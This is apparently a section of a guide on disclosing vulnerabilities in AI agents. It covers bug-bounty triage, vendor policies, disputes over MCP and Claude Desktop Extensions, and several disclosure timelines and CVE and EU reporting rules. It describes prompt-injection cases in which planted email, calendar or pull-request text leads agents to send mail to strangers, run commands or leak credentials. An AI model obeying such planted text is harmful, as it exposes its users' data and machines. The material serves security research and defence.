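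## How developers decide whether a report counts

When the report about the mail assistant arrives, someone on the developer's security team triages it, which means deciding whether to act on it. The triager checks whether the programme covers the product and this type of problem, tries to repeat the attack, works out whether it crosses a boundary the developer claims to defend, and estimates how much harm it could do.

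Even a good report can fail at any of these steps. The programme may cover the assistant but not the mail server, which another company runs. The attack worked in 14 of 40 runs, so a triager who tries it three times has about a 27% chance (0.65³) of never seeing it work and may close the report as not reproducible.

The hardest part of assessing an architectural weakness is usually deciding whether it crosses a security boundary. The mail assistant's user gave it permission to read and send mail, and it did both, so the violation is less obvious than when one bank customer can see another's account. The report counts only if the developer accepts that a stranger's email shouldn't determine where the user's mail goes. A clear threat model would settle this before anyone sends a report.

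An attack's severity depends on the assistant's settings. If the assistant sends mail without asking by default, a stranger can attack any user. If users first have to switch approvals off, fewer people are at risk, and the developer may argue that those people accepted the risk. The finder and the developer can therefore give the same attack very different CVSS scores if they assume different settings.

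### The policies of 264 AI vendors

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how AI companies handle these questions in their published policies. They took 264 companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and searched for each company's policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They also compared archived versions of the policies up to August 2025.

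The researchers found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 of the companies (36%). Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 8% gave only a contact address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities, but 48% of those that provide models did.

The policies that do mention AI treat different kinds of problem very differently:

| Kind of problem | Mentions as in scope | Mentions as out of scope |
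|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The work-management company Asana has considered reports of prompt injection since 2020. Google said it excluded jailbreaking because it affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Indirect prompt injection, however, harms someone other than the attacker, which probably helps explain why more policies accept it.

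These numbers are small and come from written policies rather than decisions on actual reports, but they suggest that a report's title matters. The invoice attack could go in any of the first three rows, and a finder who calls it "unauthorised sending of a user's invoices" has a better chance of having it accepted than one who calls it "prompt injection".

Among vendors that explained why they excluded an issue, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said the problem couldn't be reproduced reliably, four considered the risk low, and two said they couldn't patch it. A finder can answer objections about impact and reproducibility with better evidence. The objection that the behaviour is expected is harder to answer for an architectural weakness, because each part of the system does behave as expected.

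Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" vendors address AI reports in their policies. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage such reports and explain what qualifies. Another 29, such as Amazon and Apple, add AI products or problems to their existing lists. The remaining eight take AI reports through a separate channel and don't pay for them.

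The 115 "silent" vendors accept security reports but don't mention AI in their own policies. They may still accept reports about AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a code editor, was one of them, but it had already patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run code through its agent.

The name of the last profile, "restrictive", is a little misleading, because only seven of its 103 vendors explicitly refuse AI reports. The other 96 have no reporting channel for any kind of vulnerability. A vendor in that group may simply be a young company that hasn't set up a security inbox.

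Of 33 bug bounties with public reward information for AI reports, 20 used the same price list as for other vulnerabilities. Nine paid more for AI reports than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less.

### What four large developers accept

In October 2023, Google published criteria for AI reports that included prompt attacks, with rewards depending on the severity of the attack and the type of product (Google, 2023). A March 2025 copy of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* separates security vulnerabilities, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features" and need protections against exploitation at scale. This division doesn't fit agents neatly, because sending mail is a feature, but sending it to an address chosen by a stranger is a fault that a recipient check could fix.

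In October 2025, Google launched a separate reward programme for AI products. According to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, the programme's examples of qualifying reports include a prompt injection that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker, and an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door. Both involve a harmful action, so a report that only shows a Google model repeating a planted sentence would probably not qualify.

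Google's AI bug bounty pays up to $20,000 for "rogue actions" in flagship products, including Gmail and Google Calendar, and up to $30,000 with bonuses, according to McDade (2025) in *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. Particle News' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* lists base maximums of $15,000 for theft of sensitive data and $5,000 for problems such as phishing. The programme is not intended to reward jailbreaks or hallucinations.

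OpenAI now pays for some reports of AI issues through its Safety Bug Bounty, which launched on 25 March 2026 according to Digital Applied's *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty* (2026). Previously, in the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, it was one of the eight companies with a separate, unpaid channel for these issues, and it argued that problems with a model were unsuitable for a bounty because nobody could fix them directly. Digital Applied gives the maximum reward as $100,000, but this is a secondhand figure from a company blog and is worth checking against OpenAI's own terms.

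OpenAI's new programme covers attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the programme rewards design as well as implementation issues if they lead to material harm. That wording helps people who find architectural weaknesses, because they may have no faulty line of code to point to.

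OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* also requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. The invoice attack works 35% of the time, so it would not qualify. But a stranger can send two emails, and if the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 58% of the time (1 − 0.65²). The finder could therefore define the attack as a pair of emails. To be reasonably sure of passing, they would need about 27 successes in 40 tests of the pair, which puts the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval just above 50%.

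A threshold like this saves triagers from investigating one-off results. It measures danger less well, because an attacker can try many times. It also measures the model more than the harness. If a model proposes a forbidden call in 5% of runs and the harness executes it every time, the harness is missing a check, just as it would be with a weaker model.

Anthropic sought reports of safety problems in Claude's models when Piao and colleagues studied its policy. But its bounty for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers only the software development kits (SDKs) that Anthropic maintains, according to a notice copied in February 2026 from the MCP repository for reference servers. The notice excludes the reference servers because they are teaching examples not meant for production, though Glow Labs found that people install such servers for real work anyway. Anthropic also pays for reports about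 its coding agent, as Meged's bounties show.

Microsoft made more AI-related changes to its policy than any other vendor in the study, mostly to its rewards. By August 2025 it had a separate table of severity ratings for common vulnerabilities in AI systems, with descriptions of what qualifies. One category, for example, covers inputs that reliably make a model produce a very unexpected output. Finders can use the published ratings to estimate severity before sending a report, and both sides can refer to specific criteria if they disagree.

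### OX Security and the command that MCP runs

A developer can also agree that an attack works and still reject the report because the product is working as designed. One such dispute in 2026 concerned how MCP starts local servers. A client can connect to a server on the same machine through "stdio", the standard input and output that programs use to exchange text. The client runs a command stored in its settings, and this command is supposed to start an MCP server.

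OX Security found that the client runs whatever command it receives. If the program isn't an MCP server, the client reports an error, but only after the program has run. This is harmless when users write their own settings, since they could run the same command themselves, but dangerous when an application lets someone else supply the command.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports successful tests on six live platforms. LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, gave a session token to any visitor, who could then add a server and run commands without logging in. Letta AI's settings page offered only remote servers, but the software behind it also accepted local ones. In Windsurf, a code editor, planted text could make the agent add a command to the settings file, and the command then ran without a click. Kiro had a very similar weakness.

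OX Security contacted Anthropic in January 2026 and published its findings in April. It wanted a fix in the official SDKs so that every product built on them would benefit. It suggested that developers define the permitted commands in advance and let users choose from them, or at least set an explicit flag before the SDK runs arbitrary commands. Anthropic declined. In a reply quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, it called the behaviour an explicit part of how these servers work and added, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default."

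Other companies gave similar answers. LangChain said application authors were responsible for checking untrusted input, and FastMCP, another toolkit for MCP, said the specification called for starting a program. Cursor pointed out that users have to accept a change to its settings file. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's only apparent action was to update its guidance to recommend using MCP adapters "with caution".

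Anthropic's argument is strongest for the basic function of starting a local server, which requires running a command. A person who can already run any program on their own machine gains nothing from this function. Similarly, the Model Context Protocol project's current policy (copy from July 2026) says that a malicious local server can already run code because the user has started it, and that the stdio connection "is not a sandbox".

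That reasoning covers a user who runs a bad server, but in the LangFlow attack a stranger chose which program to run on someone else's machine. LangFlow's developers could fix this by requiring a login and refusing local commands from visitors, so Anthropic had a fair reason not to treat every such case as a vulnerability in its SDK.

OX Security's best argument is that so many teams had made the same mistake. It made more than 30 disclosures, and its published table of ten affected products marked only three as patched. Flowise, another tool for building agents, allowed only certain commands and removed special characters. OX Security got around these protections by using a permitted command with an option that runs another program, much as Meged did with Git. A fixed list of complete commands would have blocked this, so integrators can write a safe check, but the bypass is a good reason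 to supply that check once in the SDK instead of expecting every team to invent it.

Making the safer design the default would have drawbacks. BD TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* explains that the vendors want MCP to stay flexible enough for developers to start whatever they need. A code editor that lets people install any server can't use a short fixed list. A flag would be easier to adopt, although existing applications would stop working until their developers added it. Some developers would add it without thinking, but a reviewer could at least search the code for it.

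OX Security's estimate of the scale, more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, needs more caution. flyingpenguin's figures for three packages add up to 152 million downloads, but two of those packages depend on the third, so one installation can be counted more than once. Many of those installations also never take commands from strangers. The six live platforms are better evidence that the problem is real. flyingpenguin's writer strongly supports OX Security's case and promotes his own alternative to MCP's default setup.

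### LayerX and the calendar event

In February 2026, the browser security company LayerX published an account of a dispute that was closer to the mail assistant case. It concerned Claude Desktop Extensions, which are MCP servers that people can install in Anthropic's desktop application with one click. They run outside any sandbox, with the user's full privileges. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a test with two connected tools, one that read Google Calendar and one that could run commands on the computer.

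The user asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it". One event contained instructions to download and run code, and Claude passed them to a tool that runs commands. LayerX rated the severity 10.0, the maximum, and reported that 50 extensions and more than 10,000 users were affected. It argued that calendar text should not reach such a tool unless the user has explicitly agreed at least once.

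Anthropic told LayerX that a flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions "falls outside our current threat model". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, Anthropic described the extensions as local development tools that users choose, configure and give permissions to. A spokesperson added that the user in the test must have installed the tools intentionally and allowed them to run without prompts. The company recommends the same care as with any other third-party software.

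LayerX says the attack produced no confirmation prompt, and Anthropic says the user had turned the prompts off. These claims can both be true, but LayerX's report doesn't give the test machine's approval settings, which are needed to judge the dispute. If the command tool ran without a prompt under default settings, Anthropic's argument about permission would be much weaker.

A score of 10.0 is hard to justify in either case, because the user had to ask Claude to act on the calendar. The request was also unusually open-ended, like the to-do list in the AutoDojo tests. A user who asked only for a list of meetings would have been harder to attack.

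Even so, Anthropic's comparison with ordinary software is incomplete, because someone who installs a calendar program and a command-line program doesn't expect a calendar invitation to run commands. The user may never have considered what the two tools could do together, but Anthropic's application has access to both and could ask again before running a command in a session that has read outside text, even if the user normally lets the command tool run freely. This would interrupt some legitimate automation, but users who depend on that could turn the check off.

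Roy Paz of LayerX responded by calling for a shared-responsibility model that makes clear who secures each layer. Users already have plenty of responsibility, and they need enough information to exercise it. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* names developers, server operators and security professionals as its main readers. Documenting a risk there is a reasonable way to warn an integrator, but a person who clicks "install" in a desktop application is unlikely to have seen it.

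### Whether prompt injection is the thing to report

A triager who receives separate reports of attacks through a stranger's email, a calendar event and a web page may treat all three as prompt injection and close two as duplicates. Joseph Thacker, who looks for bugs in AI products, says this has cost him and other finders money. In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, he estimates that in about 95% of cases the injection is only the delivery mechanism, and the reportable bug is what the application lets the model do afterwards.

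He gives three examples involving an assistant that reads email. In the first, the assistant displays an image from an attacker's site, and the image's address contains private data. The developer could block images from unapproved sites or have the assistant ask the user before loading them. In the second, the assistant emails a summary to the attacker, which the developer could prevent by requiring approval before sending. In the third, the assistant opens a web address containing the data, which the developer could prevent by allowing only addresses that the user has supplied. The same planted text could start all three attacks, but fixing one would leave the other two possible.

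Michael Bargury, another security researcher, objects to the reporting process itself. In mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, he argues that prompt injection can't be fixed, so blocking one successful injection only creates an illusion of safety because another will work, often on the same day. Giving an agent more ways to help its user also gives an attacker more ways to misuse it, and vendors choose how much of this risk to accept. If people report every successful injection privately, customers never see the results of that choice.

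Bargury therefore compares prompt injections to malware. Security teams share information about new malware so that others can protect themselves, rather than reporting each piece privately to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. He would reserve private disclosure for mistakes that a vendor can fix, and he wants those reports to be about the agent's architecture instead of a particular prompt.

Thacker's and Bargury's positions are closer than their titles suggest. Both writers would want the finder of the invoice attack to report the missing check on recipients, and neither would accept a fix that only blocked the wording of the stranger's email. If a planted text works only because a model is easily misled, Thacker would ask what harm it enables, while Bargury would let the finder publish it.

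Thacker treats two reports as separate if they need different fixes, which gives triagers a useful test. But this approach can also encourage developers to block one route at a time, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. A triager could record each route separately, so that each finder gets credit, and link the records to the shared weakness, so that someone considers a broader fix.

Thacker also makes an exception for cases where the model's judgement is itself the product. His example is an assistant that reads security logs and decides which events deserve an alert. An attacker who can write to the logs might inject text that makes it ignore a real break-in. Thacker sees no architectural control that could prevent this, but the operator could partly prevent it by running ordinary detection rules alongside the model and letting the model add alerts, not cancel them. The attacker could still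 hide events the rules don't cover, and for those Thacker is right to treat the injection as a vulnerability in its own right.

Bargury's malware comparison fits a demonstration against an agent whose risks are already public, but it fits the invoice attack less well. There, the developer could add a recipient check within weeks, and publishing a working email before then would put users at risk. The finder often can't tell from outside which situation applies. A private report with a publication date has few drawbacks and gives the developer a chance to respond. If the developer says the behaviour is intended, Bargury's case for publishing becomes much stronger, because there is no fix to wait for.

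His broader claim that prompt injection can't be fixed also applies more to models than to whole systems. CaMeL or a read-only token can still limit the damage, but either makes the agent somewhat less useful, which supports his view that the vendor is making a trade-off. Some trade-offs are better than others, though, and a report can show that the vendor's choice exposes users to more risk than the product needs.

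### Declining a fix without hiding the risk

Triage often ends with a report either accepted or closed, and neither outcome suits a weakness that the developer understands and has decided to keep. The developer could instead publicly document it as a limitation. Advice to use a product "with caution" isn't enough, because readers can't tell from it what to avoid. The MCP policy's statement that stdio is not a sandbox is much better, because an integrator can respond by adding one.

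A useful entry would let someone work out whether they are affected and what to change. For the calendar case, with Anthropic's account of the permissions taken as correct, it might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Text in a calendar event can lead the assistant to run commands through an installed extension |
| Conditions | The user has connected a calendar and a command tool, and lets the command tool run without asking |
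| Possible attacker | Anyone who can put an event in the user's calendar |
| Harm | Commands run with the user's full privileges |
| Boundary not defended | The application doesn't check whether the user's request or outside text led to a command |
| What users can do | Require approval for every command, remove one of the tools, or run the application on an isolated machine |
| What would reopen the report | The attack works under default settings or with approvals on |
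| Responsibility and review | A named team reviews the decision by a stated date and whenever the permissions change |

The developer should show the user a short version of this when the risk appears, which in this case would be when the user connects the second tool or turns off approvals. Integrators also need the entry in the SDK's documentation, next to the function that creates the risk and in a form that their own security teams can find.

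The developer should also tell the finder that they are free to publish, since it makes little sense to call a behaviour intended and then ask someone to keep it secret. OX Security told Anthropic that it planned to publish its findings, and Anthropic didn't object.

The row on what would reopen the report protects the developer as well as users, because the finder can test a specific claim instead of arguing about whether the design is acceptable. Anthropic did something similar when it told Meged what further evidence would interest it.

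## From accepted report to fix and public notice

Suppose the mail assistant's developer accepts the report about the invoices. The finder sent it on 1 March and proposed to publish on 30 May, so the developer has 90 days to build the recipient check, make sure it works and tell customers.

The first stage is acknowledgement, in which a person at the company confirms that they have the report, names a contact and says when the next update will come. An automatic ticket number isn't enough, because the finder still can't tell whether the investigation is slow or nobody has read the report.

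The developer may fix the weakness in two parts, first requiring approval for new recipients, which could take a week or two, and later tracking where every address came from, which could take months. The finder then retests with the original emails, and the developer tests the harness by sending it forbidden calls directly. Meanwhile, the weakness is assigned a CVE identifier so that the advisory, the release notes and customers' scanners all refer to it the same way. The advisory should come out with the fixed version. The finder publishes the details on the same day, or a little later if customers need time to update.

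Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) describes a weakness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that let a folder with malicious settings run an attacker's code when a user opened it. OpenAI received the report on 2 June 2026 and issued an update and a CVE. The coordinated advisory came out on 10 September, 100 days after the report. The finder had help from Zero Day Initiative, which routinely handles such disclosures, but many finders have to chase the developer themselves.

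### Cline's unread report and unfinished fix

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose developer has announced five million installs. In December 2025, its maintainers set up an AI agent on GitHub to sort new issues. The agent could run shell commands, and any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue. In *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), security researcher Adnan Khan describes how an issue's title could make the agent run an attacker's code.

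The sorting agent had few permissions, but it shared a cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker could replace files in the cache, wait for the nightly workflow to load them, and steal that workflow's publishing tokens. Those tokens could also publish ordinary releases. The VS Code marketplace, for example, ties a token to the publisher, not to one product.

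Khan reported this on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting form and by email. He later wrote to a Cline developer, messaged the chief executive and emailed the company again, but received only a ticket number. He published on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and started replacing its credentials, according to *Post-mortem*, the company's account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026).

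In the rush, Cline deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line version. Staff checked npm's management page and saw no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one. On 10 February someone wrote anonymously to Khan, claiming to hold working credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had replaced everything.

On 17 February someone used the old token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. This version also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on users' machines. Cline released a clean version and revoked the right token about eight hours later. The rest of the package was unchanged, so the harm was small, but someone could have used the same token to publish malware.

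Cline would have caught the mistake if it had tested whether npm still accepted the old token. It now requires that kind of check after replacing a credential. It has also stopped using long-lived npm tokens, which is the better fix because there is no old token that someone could forget to revoke.

### Who assigns a CVE

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) are organisations that each assign CVE identifiers within an agreed scope. There were 502 at the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Many are software developers that assign identifiers for their own products and make the first decision on whether to assign one.

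A finder whose report the developer has closed as "working as designed" can still ask for an identifier elsewhere, though they will need to show that the behaviour is a vulnerability. MITRE (2026) acts as a CNA of last resort, typically when a product's supplier has no CNA or when there is a valid dispute over a CNA's decision.

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for the software, services and open-source projects it develops, maintains or distributes (Callahan, 2026). This should make it quicker to get CVE identifiers for vulnerabilities in Claude products. It also means Anthropic makes the first decision on reports like LayerX's, which it had earlier placed outside its threat model.

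Weaknesses in hosted services often have no CVE because the CVE system developed around installed software. When a company fixes an assistant on its own servers, customers have nothing to update and scanners have no version number to check. For a time, only the provider could assign or request a CVE for a hosted service. The CVE rules later dropped that restriction and added a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. They also barred CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) from basing the decision to assign a CVE solely on whether a product runs in the cloud or uses AI. EchoLeak got a CVE even though Microsoft's customers had nothing to install.

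The latest edition of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on 25 August, does not let a CNA refuse a CVE just because the flaw is in a hosted service. A provider that has already fixed the flaw has little reason to request one, but customers would still benefit, because they could use the record's dates to decide which period of their logs to check.

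A flaw in a shared design is harder to record because a CVE normally names a product and its affected versions. Several organisations fixed the same request-forgery flaw in their MCP servers, but a scanner that looks for the CVE for Google's server won't find the flaw in anyone else's.

Guidance for a CVE Program pilot with frontier AI companies says that any public disclosure that meets the assignment criteria should get a CVE, however low its severity. But it advises against assigning one when the vulnerable installation is unsupported or has no meaningful real-world security relevance. That could exclude a combination of tools that a developer doesn't officially support, even if many people use it.

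### Fixes without a public notice

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent with more than 218,000 stars on GitHub. When a user signs in to a remote MCP server, the server supplies the address of a login page. On Windows, OpenCode passed this address to PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line program, which could treat part of it as a command. A malicious server could therefore run code on the user's machine.

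Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Pillar Security privately reported a flaw in OpenCode to its developer, Anomaly, at the end of August. About a month later, Anomaly replied that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model. Anomaly still fixed the flaw on 28 September, in version 1.18.33, but issued no CVE or advisory. Pillar published its findings on 19 October.

Anomaly's answer would make more sense for a local MCP server, which is a program the user has chosen to run. A remote server runs on someone else's machine, and signing in to it shouldn't let the server run commands on the user's machine. The flaw was serious, though Pillar's severity score of 9.8 may be a little high, since the user first has to connect to the attacker's server.

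The silent fix also favours attackers. OpenCode's code is public, so anyone can find the flaw by comparing versions, while a company that relies on scanners gets no alert. OpenCode added a check on the type of address, but Pillar says the change that mattered was updating a third-party component that had failed to quote the address properly. Other products that use the old component may need the same update, and an advisory could have alerted their developers.

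Aonan Guan's reports led to less complete fixes. Guan (2026), *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, describes attacks on three agents that work in GitHub repositories: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Text in a pull request, issue or comment made each agent reveal secrets on GitHub, so the attacker didn't need a separate server. Researchers from Johns Hopkins University helped Guan test the Google and GitHub agents.

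Anthropic received its report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could also steal access tokens. Guan showed that it could. In November the company raised the severity from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid him $100. It blocked the command he had used to list running programs, but Guan says another common command gives the same information. Anthropic also added a warning to its documentation. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the documentation says the tool isn't hardened against prompt injection and should review only trusted pull requests. The documentation also recommends that a maintainer approve workflows started by outside contributors.

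Google paid $1,337. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google responded by adding protective instructions to the agent's system prompt (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*). The fix was partial because the agent kept the same tools.

GitHub first closed Guan's report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. He replied by pointing to code in Copilot's harness that removed secrets from the environment of any command the agent ran, which showed that GitHub had meant to keep them from the agent. But a command could still read the secrets from other running processes. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It called the problem "a previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict the exposure further. Guan's reply is a good model for finders who are told that a behaviour is expected, because a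 developer's safeguards can show which boundary it meant to defend.

None of the three companies issued a CVE or an advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. Guan says he knows some users have pinned a vulnerable version. Pinning protects them from malicious updates, but they depend on notices to learn when to upgrade. A warning in the documentation helps people setting up the tool, but few people reread it once the tool is working.

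The number of exposed repositories is uncertain. By default, GitHub doesn't give secrets to workflows started by a pull request from an outsider's copy of the code, so an attack by that route works only if the repository has changed this setting.

An advisory for Anthropic's tool would also need careful wording, because listing the version that blocked one command as "fixed" would give users false confidence. A CVE record doesn't require a fix, so Anthropic could have listed every version as affected and repeated its advice about outside contributors. Anthropic's practice has varied since then. Guan says the company silently patched a bypass of Claude Code's network sandbox (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*). Meged's work on Claude Code did lead to a CVE, though Underhill reports that Anthropic issued multiple patches before assigning it.

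### Publishing before there is a fix

On Windows, the code editor Cursor looks for the program Git in several places, including the project folder. If an attacker puts a program with Git's name there, Cursor runs it without asking as soon as someone opens the folder. The security company Mindgard demonstrated this with a renamed copy of the Windows calculator (*Cursor 0day*, 2026). This is a coding error that an attacker can exploit without misleading a model, but the dispute about it centered on Cursor's threat model.

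Mindgard emailed Cursor's security address on 15 December 2025. A month later, Cursor's security chief explained that an automated invitation to the company's bug bounty had failed, and invited Mindgard manually. HackerOne, which handled the reports, closed the new submission as out of scope, then reopened it the same day after reproducing the attack. HackerOne confirmed on 20 January that Cursor had the details. Mindgard asked for updates until April, and told HackerOne in June that it intended to publish. Mindgard released the full details on 14 July, while Cursor was still vulnerable.

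Cursor then replied through the press. According to Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* (2026), Cursor considers customers responsible for judging the repositories they open, so the report fell outside both its bug bounty and its definition of a security issue. Cursor acknowledged that it should have told Mindgard this. It also recommended Workspace Trust, a setting that restricts what unfamiliar folders can do. Mindgard objects that the setting is off by default, that its restricted mode disables the AI features, and that Cursor hasn't shown that the setting stops this attack.

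Cursor's argument is weak because people often open a folder to decide whether to trust it. OpenAI accepted a similar problem in Codex as a vulnerability, and several Git tools have fixed almost the same error as Cursor's. Even if Cursor had been right, it could have given this answer in January. Mindgard could then have challenged it, or warned users six months earlier.

The dates show how differently these cases went:

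| Product | Reported | Details published | Time between | State of the fix at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 2 June 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 100 days | Update and CVE available |
| OpenCode | End of August 2026 | 19 October 2026 | About 7 weeks | Fixed three weeks earlier, without notice |
| Claude Code Security Review | October 2025 | 15 April 2026 | About 6 months | One command blocked; warning in the documentation |
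| Cursor | 15 December 2025 | 14 July 2026 | 211 days | None |
| Cline | 1 January 2026 | 9 February 2026 | 39 days | None; workflows removed within 30 minutes |

Codex took longer than Cline or OpenCode, so a long wait doesn't by itself mean that a disclosure went badly. It matters more whether the developer is working on the problem and keeping the finder informed.

Publishing early helps users if they can do something to protect themselves. Mindgard advised administrators to stop programs with the affected name from running inside project folders, and individuals to open unfamiliar code only in an isolated environment. Khan told Cline's users to turn off automatic updates. These measures are inconvenient, and users would have had little reason to take them without knowing about the risk.

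Attackers can read the same posts. Mindgard couldn't have told Cursor users what to block without revealing the attack, even in a one-sentence warning. Many users don't follow security news, so they remained exposed while more people learned how to attack them.

Cline is an ambiguous example of this harm. The attack came eight days after Khan's post, but the thief probably had the token before then. Khan had found suspicious failures in the nightly release workflow between 31 January and 3 February, before he published anything. Cline also removed the vulnerable workflows within half an hour of his post, which left little time for a new attacker to steal a token. Khan couldn't confirm that the thief got in through the issue-sorting agent. The post may still have encouraged the thief to use the token before it stopped working.

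The failures also resembled traces left by Cacheract, a tool Khan had released earlier to demonstrate attacks on GitHub's cache. If the attacker used it, Khan's release of the tool may have helped them more than the post about Cline. A ready-made tool saves attackers more work than a description does, and users don't need one to protect themselves.

Rein Security reported a chain of five weaknesses in a shopping assistant to the large retailer that ran it on 13 March 2026. It published the chain on 16 July, while it was still unfixed, but withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026). Other companies could learn from the design while attackers had to guess the target, but the retailer's customers couldn't tell whether they were affected. This compromise suits a hosted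 service better than an installed product, because customers of a hosted service can do little except stop using it.

The case for publishing is strongest when the developer has refused to act or stopped answering, and users can protect themselves now. The Cline case met both conditions, even though Khan waited less than half of the 90 days that finders often allow. If a developer is making progress and users have no useful workaround, waiting a few more weeks to publish will usually protect more people.

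### Slow repairs and copied designs

A fixed deadline works less well when the repair is a redesign. The mail assistant's developer might need nine months to make it track the source of every address, and the finder shouldn't have to keep the weakness secret that long. The 90-day deadline could instead apply to adding the temporary approval step and publishing a notice. In the notice, the developer would explain which risk remains, which setting reduces it and when the redesign should be finished. GitHub's statement that it was exploring further restrictions included none of this information.

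The finder can describe the path from a stranger's email to the sending tool without publishing a working attack email. Administrators need to know about the path, but the exact wording of the email wouldn't help them much. Skilled attackers could still write one themselves, so withholding it only delays attacks.

If many products copy one design, the first fix can expose the others. Suppose five mail assistants use the same unsafe sending component. When one developer publishes an advisory, attackers will try the same attack on the other four. The finder can give all five developers the same publication date and ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to help, although every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. It is best to agree on the date at the start so that one slow developer can't delay the others indefinitely.

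Private disclosure also can't reach developers the finder has never heard of. Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (September 2025) warned that many MCP clients did not validate the login address a server gave them, which could let a malicious server take over a user's computer. Pillar reported OpenCode's flaw in the same step almost a year later. The details differed, since an address that looked valid could still be used to attack OpenCode, but the earlier publication gave every MCP client developer a reason to examine that step. When a design is widely copied, public notice is often the only warning small projects get, which is a good reason to include a test they can run on their own code.

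### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for makers of hardware and software. Its reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026. Under the regulation as the EU adopted it in 2024, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must:

- send an early warning within 24 hours;
- send a fuller notification within 72 hours;
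- send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available.

The reports go to a national cyber response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Severe incidents that affect a product's security have the same first two deadlines, and the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, what they can do about it.

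The Act covers "products with digital elements", including commercial software that connects to a device or network. It also covers remote processing that the manufacturer provides and the product needs to work. The Act would normally cover a coding agent that people install on their laptops, along with the developer's online service behind it. It generally would not cover an assistant that people use only through a website, though other laws may apply to the provider. The manufacturer's duties also don't apply to open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Some agents combine free code with paid services, so their developers may need legal advice on whether the duties apply to them. The reporting duty includes products that were already on the market.

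The duty would not have required a report about every case in this section. Neither Pillar's report on OpenCode nor Mindgard's on Cursor describes a known attack on users, and a vulnerability that nobody has exploited doesn't trigger the duty. The unauthorised Cline release would be more likely to require a report if it happened today, because an outsider put unwanted code into a product and distributed it to users. Cline published its full account a week after the attack, well after the first two deadlines would have passed.

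From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and publish information about vulnerabilities once they have released a fix. They may delay publication in justified cases, for example to give users time to update. A permanently silent fix like OpenCode's would be hard to reconcile with that duty if the Act applies to the product.

Publishing a CVE record doesn't replace reporting to the authorities under the Cyber Resilience Act. People often misunderstand how the two relate, according to *On 6 August 2026, ENISA Announced Its CVE Root Now Covers 20* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. A CVE record is public notice of a vulnerability, whether or not anyone has exploited it, while the Act's first notice alerts the authorities to an attack that may still be going on.

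Government agencies are also encouraging AI companies to take part in the CVE system. Infosecurity Magazine reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, says these companies will play a bigger role, and that a disclosure expert at ENISA would welcome them as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). More CNAs could speed up the assignment of identifiers, but wouldn't settle which behaviour counts as a vulnerability.

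### When a developer's own agent causes harm

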